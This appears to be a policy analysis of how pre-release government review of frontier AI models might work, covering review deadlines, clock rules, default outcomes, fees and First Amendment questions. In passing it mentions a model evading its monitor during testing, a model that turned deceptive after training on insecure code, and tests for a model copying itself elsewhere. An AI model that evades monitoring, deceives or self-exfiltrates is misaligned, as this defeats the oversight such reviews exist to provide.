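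No outside tester's report or legally required filing stopped a release in these cases. As with government review, one could stop a release without any public record of it. To find such cases, researchers would need the launch date the company had planned before testing began, the date it received each finding, and a list of what it changed before release.

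## What the evidence implies for reviewing AI models before release

Most of the evidence on slow reviews concerns drugs, medical devices and construction projects. How much of it applies to AI depends on how closely an AI model resembles them.

### How far the FDA comparison holds

Carpenter, who led much of the research on drug deadlines, and Carson Ezell compared drug and AI review in a 2024 paper, *An FDA for AI?* They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run certain experiments and the government grants or refuses a license based at least partly on the results. They concluded that simply copying the FDA would work poorly for frontier AI. Officials would struggle to define the product, and nobody can yet reliably estimate how likely the harms are. Harm can also spread beyond a model's users, and several companies may share the work of building and deploying the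 model. Carpenter and Ezell thought better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) cites their paper but still urges policymakers to consider approval regulation seriously. It makes seven recommendations for how to prepare, three of them urgent. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers regulators other than the FDA. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design separately from its production, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses both the construction of a reactor and its operation. Under a system like the nuclear one, a developer might need permission to train a model and again to release it.

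Mark and Scher expect AI approval to be more agile than these older systems, but also warn that agency procedure may be too slow for AI. The evidence better supports the warning. Drug and environmental reviewers did speed up, but it took years and, in the FDA's case, a lot of money.

A drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval, but a developer may change an AI model every few weeks by adjusting its safeguards or its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds). An approval can therefore cover a version that customers soon stop using. The FDA's change control plans deal with this for narrow medical software, but they need a fixed test for each change, and nobody has agreed on such tests for general-purpose models.

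Without agreed measures of safety, early reviews will probably be slow even for harmless models. The first medical device of its kind waited longer than later ones, largely because reviewers were still deciding what evidence to require. AI reviewers have the same problem with almost every new capability.

Researchers needed data on hundreds of drugs to find that approvals bunch before deadlines, and they still disagree about the effect on safety. AI review will produce fewer cases because there are few frontier developers. Ten or twenty models a year would be too few for that kind of study, so officials will have to learn mostly from individual reviews.

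How long a review should be depends most on whether the developer can withdraw the model after release. Suppose a model brings 1 unit of benefit a day, so a 30-day review loses 30 units. The model has a 5 percent chance of a flaw that would cause 20 units of harm a day, and the review would catch half of such flaws. If the company hosts the model and switches it off after ten days of harm, the flaw does 200 units of harm, and the review prevents an expected 5 units. If the company has published the weights and the harm continues for a year, the flaw does 7,300 units of harm, and the review prevents an expected 183 or so.

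These numbers illustrate why one review period for all models makes little sense, though they are invented and a hosted model can do permanent damage within hours. Published weights are most like a dam, which is hard to remove once built.

### What each side wants to slow down

Supporters of approval want a developer to show that a model is safe before anyone else can use it. Mark and Scher point out that the United States created its aviation regulator in response to a 1956 midair collision and argue that waiting for a comparable AI disaster may leave no chance to respond.

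*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Amodei would also let the government block a release or an internal deployment through a "well-defined administrative process" intended to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland, of the AI Futures Project forecasting group, supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so weak.

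Amodei's best-known proposal would make a company wait before using a much stronger new model to improve future frontier models. The wait would initially be 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. The rule would not stop the company from selling the model in the meantime. It aims to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a better one. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment.

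A fixed waiting period involves much less procedural friction than an approval requirement, because a company knows the end date and nobody has to judge a file. The wait is also the same length whatever testers find, unless the agency steps in.

The proposed wait might not slow AI progress much. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Researchers would lose little because they could keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they are not independent.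 Lifland also assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. If the rule exempted small improvements, a company could lose less time by upgrading its models in steps too small to trigger it.

Some people see slower progress as the main benefit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Amodei says Anthropic's six-week delay, announced in November, helped it move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is evidence that a company can use a delay well, but the figure does not show how many issues were serious or whether Anthropic could have moved the staff without the delay.

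Others think this is far too little. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits.

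David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as arguing that large labs can absorb the fixed costs, especially when they sell a single family of models, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. In an earlier interview, reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said that developers are responsible for making AI safe and that the alarm was becoming "a panic".

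Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. If testing and resident evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 percent of it, and a start-up with $40 million would spend half. But Amodei's proposals are aimed at frontier models, so they would apply to the start-up only if the law counted a customized copy of a large model as a new frontier model. A high threshold for frontier models would answer Sacks's objection, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

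A cost advantage for the market leader is not enough to prove regulatory capture. The waiting period would be an odd rule for a market leader to seek, because it holds back whoever has the strongest model while rivals catch up. The accusation of capture is more plausible for mandatory audits.

OpenAI does not want the government-controlled access it accepted for GPT-5.6 to become the long-term default, but said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, OpenAI's leaders did support limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. VandeHei and Allen say the plan would require labs to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

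Even people who want AI to develop more slowly have reason to dislike procedural friction. A harmless model with a missing document can be delayed longer than a dangerous one with perfect paperwork. A hold on public release also leaves the developer free to use the model internally, where recursive self-improvement would happen. A waiting period with a published length would slow that work more directly, and voters could see who chose it.

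### When the clock starts

A 30-day review is too short for a completeness check as long as the FDA's, but the success of the agency's electronic form for devices supports giving developers a clear list of required items.

For AI, the list of required items is hard to write. An item such as "adequate evidence of safety" would let an official find a gap in any file, while a precise list written in January might omit the most important test by June. It would be safer to keep the list short and start the clock at an event that both sides can record, such as when government testers first get working access to a named version of the model. Officials might then have three working days to report a fault or a missing document, after which the file would count as complete, as under California's building rules.

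Developers and officials could still cheat. A developer might supply a weaker version of the model or limit how many questions testers can ask each hour. Recording a digital fingerprint of the model's weights would reveal a swap, and requiring a minimum level of access would prevent overly strict limits. Officials might insist on weeks of meetings before they accept access, as some cities did with wireless companies. To prevent that, the law could let the developer start the review clock by offering access that meets the published terms.

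### Questions that stop the clock

If the review clock stops when an agency asks the applicant questions, the agency can meet its goal even though the applicant waits much longer. The delay is especially harmful for an AI model that may be replaced within months.

If reviewers could stop the clock only once to request information, they would have to read the whole file before writing the request. But this limit would suit AI testing poorly, because testers often use the last result to decide what to ask next. If a model unexpectedly finds a way around its monitor on day 22, a reviewer who has already used the one request may have to either ignore the problem or refuse the model.

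Reviewers could instead ask any number of questions while the clock runs, but stop it only once, for at most seven days. To stop it, they would have to state which risk the question concerns and how the answer could change the decision. Reviewers might put 80 questions into that one request, and a developer might answer 79 and leave out the awkward one. The FDA holds a device file until every answer arrives, which works against evasive applicants but also gives reviewers power over cooperative ones. With a seven-day cap, the clock would restart even if an answer were missing, and the reviewer could count the omission against the developer.

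### A model that changes on day 20

Suppose that on day 20 of a 30-day review, the developer decides to retrain the model to resist a newly discovered jailbreak. The reviewers receive the new version on day 26. They need 8 days to test only the change, or 25 to repeat every test.

Under a stop rule, the clock pauses on day 20 and resumes on day 26 with ten days left. Under a reset rule, it restarts from zero on day 26. Under a carry-over rule, the clock never stops, and earlier results still count for anything the developer did not change.

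The due date matters only if the reviewers have not decided by then. A default release allows the developer to release the model, while a default hold blocks release until the reviewers decide. A default escalation sends the file to a named official, who in this example has five more days to decide and must publish reasons.

| Clock rule | Days with the new version before the due date | Default release | Default hold | Default escalation |
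|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-over | 4 | Out on day 30, with the change half tested | No end date; the test of the change ends on day 34 | Official decides by day 35, with the change tested |
| Stop | 10 | Out on day 36, with the change tested | No end date; a full retest ends on day 51 | Official decides by day 41, with the change tested |
| Reset | 30 | Out on day 56, with everything retested | No end date, though a full retest ends on day 51 | Official decides by day 61, with everything retested |

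The reset lets reviewers repeat all their tests, which makes it look safest, but it also moves the due date from day 30 to day 56. A developer who expects a 26-day delay for improving a safeguard might leave the weakness alone until after the release, or not look for weaknesses during the review. Reviewers could also exploit the rule by suggesting a small improvement on day 29 to gain another month. States gained time similarly by encouraging applicants for water certificates to withdraw and resubmit their applications.

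Carry-over removes the penalty for fixing a problem, but it also lets developers swap models late in the review. If models are released by default when the clock runs out, a developer could deliver a substantially different model on day 29 and leave reviewers one day to examine it. The stop rule is a reasonable compromise because it delays the developer only by the six days it spent on the new version and leaves reviewers time to test the change.

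The stop rule works less well for large changes such as retraining, which can alter behavior the developer did not mean to change. Mark and Scher cite research in which training a model to write insecure code made it malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. A law could therefore apply the stop rule to changes in filters or instructions, and allow one reset if the developer retrains the model and a short set of standard tests gives clearly different results. The reset should depend on the test results rather than the developer's description, because developers would have an incentive to present retraining as a minor update.

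### If nobody decides in time

There are good reasons to use default release for a hosted model. It protects the developer from a silent veto, and the government can still order a withdrawal later if it has the legal power to do so. The main danger, as with California's building permits, is that unsure officials refuse early or call the file incomplete. The developer also has a reason to answer slowly and let the deadline pass.

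Publishing a model's weights by mistake may be permanent, so it is easier to justify a default hold, which blocks release until a reviewer approves it. But a default hold also gives officials the least reason to hurry. A reviewer who fears being blamed for a harmful release can avoid that blame indefinitely by doing nothing, and a developer whose model will soon be outdated may give up before anyone refuses it.

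Escalating a review to a named official makes a decision harder to avoid. Public complaints help keep FDA reviewers on schedule, and a signed decision would give critics somebody to question. But lower-level officials may pass every difficult file up to someone who might know less about the model than they do. The law also has to specify what happens if the official does nothing. One option is to allow the release of hosted models but refuse the release of published weights, with reasons given and a right to appeal.

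A developer could try to avoid the stricter rule by releasing a hosted version first and publishing the weights a month later. Publishing the weights should therefore count as a separate release, though reviewers could reuse the earlier results.

A reviewer's silence should not excuse the developer from responsibility for harm either. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. If a model could be released by default once the review clock ran out, that principle would still give a developer with doubts about the model a reason to wait. Amodei also wants to leave states free to set stricter rules in most areas. A state could then start a second review with its own clock, and a company could no longer rely on a federal limit of 30 days to know when it could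 launch nationwide.

### Publishing the dates

Outsiders can measure the difference between the FDA's review clock and the full wait because the agency publishes both. An AI reviewer could publish a similar log with the dates of first contact and working access, every stop and the reason for it, each change of version, and the final decision. The log should also include models that developers withdrew, since it would otherwise miss hidden vetoes.

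Publishing the log immediately could reveal a company's launch plans, and attackers might infer from a long stop labeled "cybersecurity" that a model is worth stealing. Removing the company's name would hide very little because there are so few developers. Publishing the dates after release, or six months after a withdrawal, would avoid most of these problems and still allow comparisons.

Agencies can also make a log look better without improving the review. They can do more work before the recorded start, as some did with environmental impact statements, or persuade a developer to be the one who requests a pause. If developers kept and published their own dates, outsiders could compare the two records. If the records differed on who was waiting for whom, the text of the agency's questions would help settle it.

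### Paying for speed

The FDA's fees paid for more reviewers, but the deadlines attached to those fees may have made some approvals less safe. This evidence therefore supports paying people who review AI models well more strongly than it supports tying that money to speed.

An office that reviews ten models a year could meet a 90 percent goal like the FDA's and still leave the most difficult one undecided. It could also return weak files quickly and count them as finished.

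Dependence on fees could be a bigger problem with so few companies. If five developers paid equal shares, each would supply a fifth of the office's budget, and in a voluntary system any of them could leave. Congress could avoid this by funding the office from general taxes or by charging a levy that developers owe whether or not they submit a model that year. A small bonus for speed might still be useful if it depended on total time and the office lost it when a later audit found that reviewers had skipped important tests. The auditors would need to be independent of both the office and the developers.

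### When permission to release becomes permission to speak

American courts have dealt with slow licensing, mostly in cases about films and adult businesses. A law that requires people to get official permission before they speak is a prior restraint, and such laws are hard to defend under the First Amendment.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing scheme because an exhibitor who appealed a refusal had no assurance of a prompt ruling. The Court held that a censor must, within a short fixed period, either license a film or go to court to stop it. The censor must prove its case there, and the court must rule quickly.

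The Court applied part of this rule to a review clock in *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990). Dallas gave its police chief 30 days to approve a license for a sexually oriented business, but the chief could not do so until health, fire and building officials had approved the premises. The city set no deadline for their inspections, so the 30-day limit did not guarantee a timely decision. The lead opinion required a decision within a reasonable time and prompt access to a court, but it did not require Dallas to start the lawsuit or carry the burden of proof.

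In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld a permit system for large park events that lacked these safeguards, because the rules did not depend on what anyone planned to say. A licensing law for AI models would therefore raise disputes over whether releasing a model is speech and whether the safety tests depend on its content.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train models but not the weights. Engineers write and discuss algorithms in readable code, while weights are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. In *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about encryption software, judges protected a researcher's human-readable source code but did not extend that protection to object code.

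The opposing argument is that a language model exists to produce expression, so a law cannot restrict the weights without restricting what people write and read with them. Mark and Scher accept that the First Amendment probably protects text that people produce with a model. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether the First Amendment protects weights, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. Mark and Scher give similar advice, which is sensible because the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question and a lawsuit could undo a system that took years to build.

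The second dispute may depend on what the test checks. Testing whether a model tries to copy itself to another computer mainly concerns conduct, while testing whether it will explain how to make a biological weapon concerns the content of its answers. Courts judge restrictions on content much more strictly. Mark and Scher think a narrow rule could survive even that stricter standard, because the Supreme Court has accepted national security as a reason to restrict some speech without proof of an imminent attack.

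If the rule does apply, a default hold with no end date would be the design most likely to fail. Escalation would also need a time limit. The export rules in *Bernstein* gave officials 90 days to decide on a license application or refer it to the president, but set no deadline after a referral. In 1999 an appeals court said this could make the 90-day limit meaningless. That ruling is not binding precedent, but an AI law that sent overdue files to a senior official without a deadline would have the same flaw.

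Secret standards would be another weakness. Courts expect a licensing law to contain clear criteria, and a developer can hardly show that officials misapplied a threshold it has never seen. The government could keep the test questions classified and still publish which kinds of capability count, or let a judge examine the secret material in private.

The voluntary review that began in 2026 formally requires no license, so a developer would first have to show that official pressure amounted to a restraint. *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) offers some support for that argument. A Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as unlawful censorship. The case would help a developer only if a court accepted that releasing a model is speech.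 That claim may be strongest when a developer wants to publish weights for anyone to study and use, which is also when the safety case for a default hold is strongest.
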